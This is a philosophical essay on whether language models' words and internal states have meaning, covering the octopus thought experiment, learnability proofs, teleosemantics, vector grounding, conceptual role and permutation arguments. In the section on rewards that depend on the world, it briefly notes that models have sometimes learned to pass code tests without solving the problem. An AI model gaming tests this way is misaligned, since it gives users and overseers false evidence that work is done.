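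They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

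O handles small talk well because it has read plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but it remembers that B used to answer long, detailed messages with phrases like "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with such a reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. O can't work out what to say from the old messages, and Bender and Koller thought it would fail at this point.

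The story supports two claims that are easily confused. The first, about behaviour, is that a system that has learned only from text will fail when it has to deal with a new situation in the world. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it produced fluent text that would not have helped someone facing a bear. In *Philosophy of understanding*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found that the best models still lapsed into incoherence, but judged that scepticism about future ones "may be premature."

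They were right about behaviour. The leading models of 2026 give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Most of them have also learned from images, but DeepSeek R1, which takes only text, can give such advice too, though it isn't a pure case because its developers trained it with feedback as well as plain text. The comparison is also unfair to O, who overheard one pair of friends, whereas a language model has probably been trained on wilderness guides. A defender of Bender and Koller could propose a stranger emergency that nobody has written about, but their claim about behaviour gets weaker each time a model handles one.

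The other claim, that O doesn't know what the words mean, does not depend on any test score. If understanding requires a link to intents and things, and O lacks that link, then O would not understand the words even if it gave A perfect advice about the bear, and A would merely have been lucky to get that advice.

The argument for this claim has a gap, though. The fact that the training text contains no intents doesn't show that they can't be inferred from it, since people often learn about things they can't observe from their effects. Astronomers, for example, learned what stars are made of from starlight alone. What people write depends partly on what they intend and partly on how the world is, so patterns in the text carry some information about both. Mathematics can help determine how much.

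### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that reads a huge amount of Java code but never sees what any program does. They argued that it could not learn to run one. Critics pointed out that programmers often write tests into their code. A program might set x to 3 and, on the next line, assert that x equals 3. Since programmers want their tests to pass, most such assertions are true, and the system could use them to learn what setting a variable does. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" are similar, because people are more likely to write them if they are true.

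In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from this kind of evidence. The learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It always gets the correct answer, which is more than any real text would offer.

The learner has to turn every expression into a representation. A separate procedure, which can't make queries, then takes any two representations and a context and must determine whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If the procedure is always right, the learner *emulates* the language's meaning.

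Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For example, a language of sums might be written with the ten digits and a plus sign. The learner lists all possible strings, shortest first and digits before the plus sign, starting with 0, 1, 2. To represent "2+2", it goes down the list asking whether each string has the same value, stops at "4", the fifth entry, and records the number 5. "3+1" also gets 5, but "2+3" gets 6 because the search stops at "5", the sixth entry. Two sums are equal exactly when their numbers match. The search always ends because an expression at least matches itself.

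The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context, as the value of "it" does in English. Merrill and colleagues built a family of simple languages to prove this. In every program, a function checks whether some number *n* is less than M. The number *n* varies between programs, while M, which may be infinite, is fixed for the whole language and hidden from the learner. The learner has to represent the function so that the separate procedure can tell, for every *n*, whether the function returns True.

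Suppose the learner tries *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000, hears "yes" each time, and stops.

| *n* | Result if M is 1,001 | Result if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The answers so far are the same for both languages, so the learner produces the same representation for both. But the languages differ at *n* = 1,001, so the representation is wrong for one of them. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because wherever the learner stops, there is a finite M just beyond that point.

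The proof is valid, but it establishes something narrower than Bender and Koller's claim. It requires the learner to be right about all of infinitely many programs. If no program used a number above a million, the learner could learn all it needed about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could ask only the same questions would fail in the same way, so the theorem's limit on what can be learned from this kind of evidence applies to people as well as machines. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code.

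The positive result is also narrow. The learner gives "2+2" and "3+1" the same label, 5, but nothing connects that label with the number four rather than with anything else. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a relation to things in the world, a system with only text does not have it in any direct sense. They asked whether the system could act as if it did.

### Context and intent

The theorem about M concerns what an expression stands for. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, look instead at what a speaker intends, which is closer to Bender and Koller's definition. They write M for the intended meaning (not the hidden number above), U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes both the situation and anything people said earlier. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once someone has the words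 splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even in context. It is small if people usually understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context can remove.

Suppose Marta sends the message "It's closed", and it is equally likely that she means the bridge, the ferry, the bank or the café. That is two bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Her husband knows where she was going, so for him there is none. A stranger who has only the two words can do no better than guess, and will be right a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove a general ceiling of this kind for any method of reading the meaning off the words:

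p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1)

Here p is the chance of guessing the right meaning, k is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. With k = 4 and two bits of uncertainty about the meaning, p is at most one quarter.

They tested the ceiling on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious, so "Have chewing gum?" means "Do *you* have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the lines left out a pronoun this way. The task was to name the pronoun from a single line, and the calculated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%. Classifiers that used the activations of six language models, three of which had also been trained on images, did barely better than the rule.

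The limit applies to people too, since a viewer who saw only one subtitle would have the same trouble as the models. In ordinary use a language model has the earlier conversation, which counts as context here and raises the limit. Cheng and Cotterell infer from their result that a system can't learn what it can't represent, but a system can fail to recover one speaker's intent on one occasion and still know the range of intents an expression can serve. For example, someone who can't tell which pronoun is missing from a line may still know that it could be "I" or "you".

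### What next-word prediction reveals about entailment

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bridge is closed to all traffic" entails "The bridge is closed to lorries." William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen showed in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that a perfect next-word predictor could reveal such relations if the people who wrote its training text never wrote anything redundant. Such writers would be as unlikely to add the sentence about lorries after the one about all traffic as to write the sentence about lorries twice, because either way the reader learns nothing new. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could therefore detect entailment by comparing how likely the sentence about lorries is in each case.

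Merrill, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on actual models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). It detected entailment well above chance, but sentences entailed by what came before tended to be relatively more likely, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. The researchers suggest this is because people often explain or sum up what they have just said.

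The result is good evidence that word prediction picks up some relations between the meanings of sentences, though the theory of why it does so was wrong. It also narrows Bender and Koller's claim. O could learn that one message follows from another, and even that two messages conflict, without being able to say which object on the beach is a coconut.

### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already made meaningful. They distinguish three ways in which people ground their words: by perceiving and handling things, by receiving reliable information from those things, and by answering to one another for what they say. Someone who writes "Snow is white" has usually seen snow, and can expect to defend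 the claim if a reader disputes it.

Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults and interprets texts, and can also go and look. A model receives the question as tokens and produces more tokens, which the user interprets, but no step in its route corresponds to going and looking. On this account, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They call this *re-quotation*, because the model rearranges quoted words and never uses them to make a claim of its own.

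They think this also explains why models make things up. They count an answer as a hallucination if it includes a claim that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources, and they hold that a system with no independent access to the facts can't avoid such answers. This inference seems hasty, because people with excellent access to the world also assert things they have no grounds for, so the errors are not evidence that a system lacks grounding.

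Much depends on what the paper counts as access. The paper argues that images don't help, because a photograph is another representation that people have made, and that even a robot only processes data from its sensors. But suppose a model reads the water level from an automatic gauge under Marta's bridge. The number rises when the river does, and nobody has described the river or interpreted the number for the model, so the reading is not text that people have already made meaningful. If it still doesn't count because it is only data, it is hard to see why signals from the eye to the brain should count. The paper answers that human perception is richer and involves experience. The argument then rests on the claim that content requires consciousness, which needs its own defence, rather than on borrowing from human text.

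Coelho Mollo and Millière propose instead that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking particular things in the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking depends on the people who wrote the text.

### Borrowed meaning

Borrowed meaning may still be meaning, even if it is parasitic. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, and everyone who talks about him relies on a chain of speakers and writers that goes back to people who did. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name can refer through such a chain even if the speaker knows almost nothing about the person named, or is mostly wrong about them. Putnam himself made a similar point about ordinary nouns in 1975. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart.

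Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the strings in a model's training data are more than shapes because they have histories that connect them to things, and that these histories may be enough for the model's words to refer. The ant's trail had no such history. On this view, Putnam's demand that a speaker be sensitive to whether apples still exist also looks too strong, since nothing that happens now could make "Aristotle" stop referring to Aristotle.

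A person who knows zebras only from a book has seen horses and stripes, so she borrows the word "zebra" with the help of words she has grounded in her own experience. A text-only model borrows every word. Harnad would say that it therefore only connects symbols to other symbols. But Kripke's account does not require a speaker to have grounded any particular word herself, and it is not obvious why borrowing should work for each word separately but fail for all of them together.

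The other difference concerns how a speaker joins the chain. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, which is why a man who calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. A parrot that squawks "Aristotle" has no such intention and refers to nobody. A language model, unlike the parrot, can distinguish the philosopher from Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, and say new things about either. But it uses the name as others do only if something inside it has the role that the intention has in a person. Otherwise it only produces the name where others would.

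## Content from causal links and selection history

When Jerry Fodor answered Searle in 1980, he thought that the right causal connections to the world might give a robot's states content, but he could not say which connections were right. He and several other philosophers spent much of the next decade looking for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories aim to explain how mental states can be about things, usually within a physicalist view of the world. The explanation can't rely on meaning or interpretation, because it would then assume what it is supposed to explain.

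Suppose a brain state, H, occurs in Marta when she sees a horse. On a causal theory, H is about horses because of how it is connected to horses. It doesn't matter whether H resembles a horse, or whether its format is like a sentence or like a picture. Her French friend could have a state that is built differently but has the same content, and so could a dog that has learned to keep away from hooves. Two states that are exactly alike could also differ in content. In Putnam's example, someone on a planet without trees has a mental picture exactly like one of our pictures of a tree, but it doesn't represent a tree. If a causal theory is true, content does not depend on words or images as such.

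### Information and the problem of error

The rings of a tree carry information about its age even if nobody counts them. Fred Dretske tried to build content from information of this sort in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Roughly, H carries the information that a horse is present if

P(horse present | H) = 1

and the probability would be less than 1 for someone who didn't know that H had occurred.

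One dark night Marta sees a cow across a field, and H occurs. She has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if cows cause five in every hundred occurrences of H, the probability of a horse given H is only 0.95, so H carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, not that a horse is present. If that is its content, H is accurate when the cow causes it, and Marta has made no mistake. A theory of content has to allow for mistakes, since a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything as being so. The same problem arises for artificial networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks what would make an activation represent a dog if a horse in poor light also triggers it.

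Dretske answered that H gets its content while Marta is learning. If her parents correct her until only horses cause H, then H carries information about horses, and it keeps this content when a cow causes it later. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. He also pointed out that if there had been a cow in the field on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused H too.

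### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was to ask which causal link depends on the other. Cows cause H in Marta only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too, because she would no longer mistake them for horses. But if cows stopped causing H, perhaps because she bought a better torch, horses would still cause it. The link with cows depends on the link with horses, but not the other way round, so H means *horse*.

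Critics replied that the link between horses and H also depends on how horses look. If things with a horse-like appearance stopped causing H, horses would stop as well, so by the same test H might mean *horse-like appearance*. Fodor answered that the link does not depend on any single appearance. Marta can recognise a horse from the front, from behind, by its smell or by the sound of its hooves, and any one of these could fail without breaking the link between H and horses.

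That is a reasonable answer, but Fodor's theory still doesn't explain why one link depends on the other. A natural explanation is that Marta has H in order to deal with horses, and reacts to the cow as she does because she is using H for that purpose. Fodor did not want to rely on purposes, whereas the rival theory starts from them.

### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce, which explains why there are hearts today. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to content. A state represents what it was selected to carry information about, and it is wrong when it occurs without that thing. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the theory to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's work in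 the mid-1980s, and Dretske soon adopted a version of it.

Millikan thought that a state's content depends on how its *consumer*, meaning whatever uses the state, responds to it. A chapter called *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, which are good ways to avoid leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. Each call is true in the situation where the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

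When H occurs, Marta fetches a halter and walks up to the animal's shoulder. This has generally worked when there was a horse and failed when there wasn't, and she still responds to H this way because of the successes. When the cow triggers H, H fails to do what it is for. A state's content also need not be its most common cause. An animal that hides at every rustle may be wrong about predators nine times out of ten, but its alarm state persists because hiding protects it when a predator is there.

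Past successes don't completely settle what H represents. Every horse Marta has caught was also a large animal with a mane, and an animal that would take a halter. Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between properties that have always occurred together, so H might represent any of these. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if we treat a theory of content as a scientific theory, which has to explain behaviour rather than satisfy metaphysicians. They may be right about coarse-grained content, but Frege wanted to know how someone can believe something of Hesperus and deny it of Phosphorus. Both names refer to Venus, so a history of dealing successfully with Venus can't distinguish the two beliefs.

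Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic doubt. In a passage that Mann (2021) quotes, they write that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" things. On this view, H could be directed at horses and help Marta catch them without having content, that is, without representing that anything is the case. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that H seems to be more than directed at horses, because its error on the dark night explains why Marta came home with an unused halter.

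### How names refer

Marta can also think about people and things she has never perceived. On Kripke's account, the names she uses refer to them through a chain of speakers that begins when someone first names the person or thing.

Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. He imagined a speaker who has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt really proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. The speaker's description fits Schmidt, but when she says "Gödel" she is still talking about Gödel.

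Putnam argued for a similar account of words for natural kinds. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth might have had the same images and descriptions in mind when they said "water", but each was talking about the liquid on her own planet.

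Gareth Evans showed that a chain of speakers is not enough to fix what a name refers to. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo is said to have applied it to the island by mistake. If reference followed the chain back to its start, the name would still refer to the mainland. Reference must also depend on what later speakers used the name for and the information they attached to it.

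Names complicate the claim that content is independent of words. No description or picture in Marta's head fixes whom she means by "Aristotle", so in that sense the content does not depend on a particular form of words. But her only link to Aristotle is through what people have said and written, so she could hardly have thoughts about him without language, although she could have H without it.

### The vector grounding problem

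A text-only model has the second kind of link to everything it writes about, including horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether this link is enough for the model's internal states to be about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They call this the *vector grounding problem*, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They posted their paper in 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

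They think that people use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it would connect a state for "horse" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Horses |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "mane" and "foal" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes "horse" to mean |
| Epistemic | Facts about horses in a database or other store of knowledge |

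Only referential grounding connects the state directly to something that isn't a representation. A stored sight of a horse represents a horse only if something connects it to horses, so linking a word to it doesn't fully explain what connects the word to horses. The same is true of linking the word to other words, to another person's understanding or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat referential grounding as the most basic kind. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they support.

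They conclude that Harnad's own solution, which relied on the senses, fails. This seems a little unfair, because in his account horses cause the sensory states, so those states are causally linked to horses too. But their point still applies to a model that only links words to images.

On this view, a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and was selected because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

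The information condition is the easier one for a language model to meet. The model's training text depends on what horses are like, through the people who wrote about them. The order of words also often follows the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered." The model's link with horses is indirect, but so is the link between enriched uranium and most people who talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish needing people to supply this link from needing them to interpret the model's states, and the first doesn't imply the second. Marta, for example, needed a teacher to learn about uranium, but her thoughts about it are still her own.

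### Selection by training

The selection condition is harder to meet, because training seems to select states only for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They describe a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Suppose a model is asked whether horses have cloven hooves and sometimes answers "Yes", which would be right for cows. The judges prefer "No", and the training makes that answer more probable. If a state carrying information about horses' hooves helps to produce the right answer, the training preserves or strengthens the state because it helps. Success now depends on what horses' hooves are like as well as on which words usually follow which.

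The model doesn't have to become reliable. When it gives a false answer, its state may be failing at its function, as H did on the dark night. A false statement by a model can then be a misrepresentation, where otherwise it might be only an improbable string of words. This is an advantage of the account, since error was the original problem for causal theories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text alone can sometimes be enough to give a model's internal states content about the world. There are countless ways to describe a horse refusing to jump a fence, and a model that tracks the situation can predict the next word of many descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them all. The best evidence comes from models trained on the moves of board games, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next. Most text is much less orderly, so they expect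 prediction to be enough only in limited domains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants that models can develop states that track features of the world, but objects that they do so by predicting text. Theories that tie meaning to things outside the head usually look instead to bodily action, social life and the pursuit of truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept a strange consequence of relying on history. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. On a strict teleosemantic theory, Swampman's states have no content, because nothing selected them. Similarly, suppose someone sets a new model's weights at random and they happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model has grounded states and the random one does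 not, though even brief training could begin to ground the random model's states.

The two models would respond identically to every probe and intervention. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the untrained one would change its answer from eight legs to six, just as it did in Claude. So if content depends on history, no experiment on a model's activations can establish that a state has content without some evidence about how the state arose. This matters little in practice, because nobody will meet such an accidental model. But it is a reason to doubt that history is part of what content *is*, rather than the usual way states get it.

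Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that further training should give a model content it would otherwise lack, when models are already impressive without that training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because a simple animal can have states with content and a complicated machine can lack them.

This answers the complaint about impressiveness but leaves a difficulty about selection. A model forms most of its state for horses while learning to predict text, and further training might leave that state mostly unchanged. Useless traits tend to disappear from a living population, so a trait's survival calls for an explanation. But a state in a network can survive just because training didn't change the weights. To show that a state survived *because* it made answers accurate, researchers would need evidence that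 the training acted on it, for example that it grew stronger on topics where judges had rewarded accuracy and not on others.

### Images and robot bodies

On this theory, giving a model pictures of horses isn't enough to make its states about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions. Its states carry information about horses because some of the photographs show real horses, but its training rewards only correct matches. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives the states any function beyond matching.

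Giving a language model a body may not ground its states either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model gets no further training from the robot's successes and failures, so its states are no more grounded than before. Images and bodies are therefore not sufficient for grounding, and they aren't necessary if training for accuracy can ground the states of a text-only model.

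Newer robot models are different, because developers train them on combinations of images, language and movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, in which at least some states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. A robot that learned to halter horses by trying would have states with a history much like H's.

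### Tracking horses or tracking raters

Horses lie down for part of their sleep, but many people think they sleep only standing up. If the people who rate a model's answers share this mistake, training will reward the model for repeating it. A state that tracked what raters believe about horses would then earn more approval than one that tracked how horses sleep. On most questions the raters are right and the two kinds of state would do equally well, so it is unclear which kind training selects for.

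*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes this objection from within teleosemantics. It concludes that states in a model trained only on text represent how words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. It adds that a system might have some abilities that bear on the world, including understanding, without having states directed at it. If so, showing that a model lacks such states might not settle whether it understands.

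*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) offers part of a reply. When a model learns to predict text, only the probability of the words affects its weights. But human raters tend to reject an answer because of what is wrong with its meaning, which is a good reason to think that further training selects for more than word statistics. This does not help with the example of horses' sleep, since a rater will reject a true answer that she believes is false.

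Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A critic could say that ratings connect a model to the world only indirectly, through raters who have dealt with horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that Marta also learned about horses partly from her parents' approval. But she then had to deal with horses herself. If her parents had taught her to approach from directly behind, a horse's reaction would soon have corrected her, whatever they believed. A text-only model that learns entirely from ratings gets no such correction.

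To explain how a model's states could have content that isn't derived from people's intentions, as a road sign's is, a selection-history theory has to rely on what the training actually rewarded, which was the raters' approval. The theory might instead say that the training was for accuracy, because the raters' job was to reward it. But the developers gave the raters that job, so the standard of success would come from the developers' intentions, and the content would begin to look derived.

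The objection is weaker when nobody's opinion decides the reward. If a program checks a sum or runs the model's code, a wrong answer fails even if every developer thinks it is right. The same is true when a robot tries to pick up a cup. Even here, a state might track the test instead of what the test is meant to measure, and models have sometimes learned to pass the tests for a piece of code without solving the problem. Still, these tests are closer to Marta's dealings with horses than a rater's opinion is, because their results depend on the world. So the case for content from selection is currently stronger for code, arithmetic and physical action than for horses.

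A model's states may also not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of these states could be partly "alien", because models have different histories and conditions for success from humans. A state that looks like *horse* to a researcher might then represent something for which there is no word, made up of facts about horses, what people say about them and what raters like to read.

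### What the outputs mean

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if a model's inner states are about horses and help to produce a sentence, then the sentence has a meaning that doesn't depend on its readers. Others argue that the sentence can be meaningful even if the inner states are not about anything.

Grindrod holds that we should not judge a model's words by theories of *mental* content, because words depend on a language that already exists. He applies Millikan's account of language instead. On that account, people have kept copying the word "horse" for centuries because using it has often made hearers think about horses, which benefited both speakers and hearers. This history gives the word a function, which each new copy inherits. A model's "horse" descends from the copies in its training text, so it has the same function.

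Grindrod also draws on Evans's account of names, in which some speakers know the person or thing named and keep the practice of using the name going, while others pick it up from them. He thinks a language model can be only the second kind of speaker. This fits Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's "Aristotle" can inherit its reference from the people who wrote the training text. It does not account for the new names that models sometimes coin.

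Inheritance by copying may also attribute meaning too widely. A parrot's "horse" also descends from human uses of the word, yet Grindrod accepts that a parrot trained to repeat a sentence has not used it meaningfully. As with "Aristotle", the difference between a model and the parrot seems to depend on what happens inside the model, even if the word's meaning comes from outside.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

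Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise by appealing to ambiguous words. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her hearers had good reason to understand her differently.

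Deferring to other speakers doesn't always remove the need for an intention. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and the first speaker's intention settles what her report means. But she can't normally assert the sentence herself without meaning one kind or the other. Many words raise the same problem without being ambiguous. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm boy if he is being compared with other five-year-olds, but false if he is being compared with people in general.

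Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. A string of letters means something only under the conventions of some language, and different conventions can give the same string different meanings. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which convention applies, within limits, since a speaker can't expect people in Toronto to realise that she means the car. So if a model has no intentions, its outputs have no meaning. They add that people can still learn true things from these outputs, even though they only seem meaningful.

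The bat and boot cases show only that an intention can select one of several meanings a sentence already has, not that the sentence would have no meaning without it. An automatic sign that lights up with BRIDGE CLOSED when the river rises is meaningful, although nobody intends anything by it at that moment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that an engineer chose those words for that purpose, whereas no developer chose the sentences that a model writes. That difference is real, but someone who thinks conventions are enough to give sentences meaning will not accept that it matters. Context may also help select the meaning. In discussing "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves set aside outputs that rely on what the user has just written.

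Their second premise is partly about what happens inside a model. They argue that a system trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. The claim about information is doubtful, since text contains a good deal of information about bats. Researchers could also test whether a model settles on one kind of bat. Suppose it writes "A bat is stuck in the window" in the middle of a story, and researchers replace its state for the animal with one for the sports equipment. If the next sentence is about a handle instead of wings, the model had a state that selected one sense of the word, as Sita's intention did. But Sita also wanted her hearers to recognise which bat she meant, and the test would not show that the model wanted this.

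## Content from inferential role, structure and interpretation

A selection-history theory implies that an untrained model has no content, even if its random weights happen to match a trained model's. Philosophers who find this hard to accept can look for content in how a system works now. They have considered the inferences a state takes part in, the relations among a system's states, and the system's behaviour as a whole.

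### Conceptual role

When Marta learns that the bridge is closed, she infers that she can't drive across it, that lorries can't either, and that the ferry will be busy. On a *conceptual role* theory, inferences and uses like these make her concept the concept of a bridge. Ned Block extended Sellars's account of linguistic meaning to mental states in his 1986 essay "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology".

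One of Block's examples is the law *f = ma*, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. A student who knows it can work out that a 2 kg trolley needs a force of 6 newtons to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, or work back from the force and acceleration to the mass. She learns the three terms together, by learning to calculate each from the other two. The equation doesn't define any one of them, and she may have no idea what mass ultimately is.

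Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use Block's example to argue that language models already have part of what gives human concepts their meaning. They point out that people can think about a perpetual motion machine, although there could never be one to refer to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house or exist only online, and still be a stamp if someone paid for it to get a letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery are related therefore has some of the concept. It can learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements.

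Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. This is also their reply to Bender and Koller's octopus, which can't tell which object is a coconut. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O can't pick it out by its chemistry, yet her word "water" has a meaning. The comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because a person who knows no chemistry can still point to water. Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent, but not that all of a system's words could lack referents at once. "Perpetual motion machine", for instance, gets its meaning partly from words like "machine", which have referents. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of researchers working on language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

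Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that conceptual role theories make it too hard for two people to share a concept. The ferry owner draws conclusions about his income from the bridge's closure that Marta would never draw. If every inference counts, they have different concepts of a bridge, and Marta's concept changes whenever she learns something new. A defender could say that only some inferences count, but nobody has found a principled way to choose them. Piantadosi and Hill accept degrees of similarity between concepts, and think that new knowledge enriches a concept without replacing it.

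In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, a person on Earth and her double reason about "water" in the same way but refer to different liquids, so inferential role alone doesn't determine reference. Block accepted this and proposed that meaning has two factors, a role inside the head and a relation to things outside it. On his view, a language model could have much of the inferential role without any of the relation to outside things.

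Even logical words illustrate the gap. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Suppose a network has two states, A and B, and an operation that combines them:

A ∗ A = A  
A ∗ B = B  
B ∗ A = B  
B ∗ B = B

If A stands for true and B for false, the operation is AND, because the result is true only when both inputs are. But if A stands for false and B for true, the same four lines define OR. The table fits both readings equally well, so to choose between them we would have to look at how the network uses A and B elsewhere, for example whether it asserts the sentences it marks with A or those it marks with B.

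### A map of three places

A *structural correspondence* is a match between the relations in one set of things and the relations in another. On Marta's map, the dot for the mill is above the dot for the bridge, which is above the dot for the church. In the valley, the mill is north of the bridge and the bridge is north of the church. The map corresponds to the valley because there is a way, *f*, of pairing dots with places such that, for any dots *x* and *y*,

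*x* is above *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) is north of *f*(*y*)

The dots on a map of a valley don't have to look like the places they stand for, and being higher on the page is a different relation from being further north. A language model's activations could match the valley in the same way, through distances between vectors. This makes the structural theory of content more plausible than Hume's view that an idea resembles its object, but it has a similar weakness, since a structure can match more than one thing.

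Hilary Putnam made the difficulty precise in *Reason, Truth and History* with what philosophers call the permutation argument. Suppose the map's key uses the symbols M, B and C, and says that M is north of B, B is north of C, M is north of C, and B is closed. The usual reading makes all four statements true. Now shift what each symbol stands for, and adjust "is north of" and "is closed" to match:

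| Symbol | Usual reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| M | the mill | the bridge |
| B | the bridge | the church |
| C | the church | the mill |
| "is north of" applies to | mill and bridge, bridge and church, mill and church | bridge and church, church and mill, bridge and mill |
| "is closed" applies to | the bridge | the church |

"B is closed" is still true, because B now stands for the church and "is closed" now applies to the church. "C is north of M" is still false, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value. There are six ways to assign three symbols to three places, and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten symbols to ten places. For each assignment, "is north of" and "is closed" can be reinterpreted so that all the true sentences stay true.

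David Lewis argued that reference favours natural properties and relations over gerrymandered ones. On this view, the permuted "is north of" can be rejected as an arbitrary list of pairs, and if the phrase has to mean north, only the usual reading of M, B and C works. But the same symbols would also fit three sisters in order of height, and being taller is as natural a relation as being further north. Lewis's principle therefore rules out many odd readings but doesn't show that the map is about the valley.

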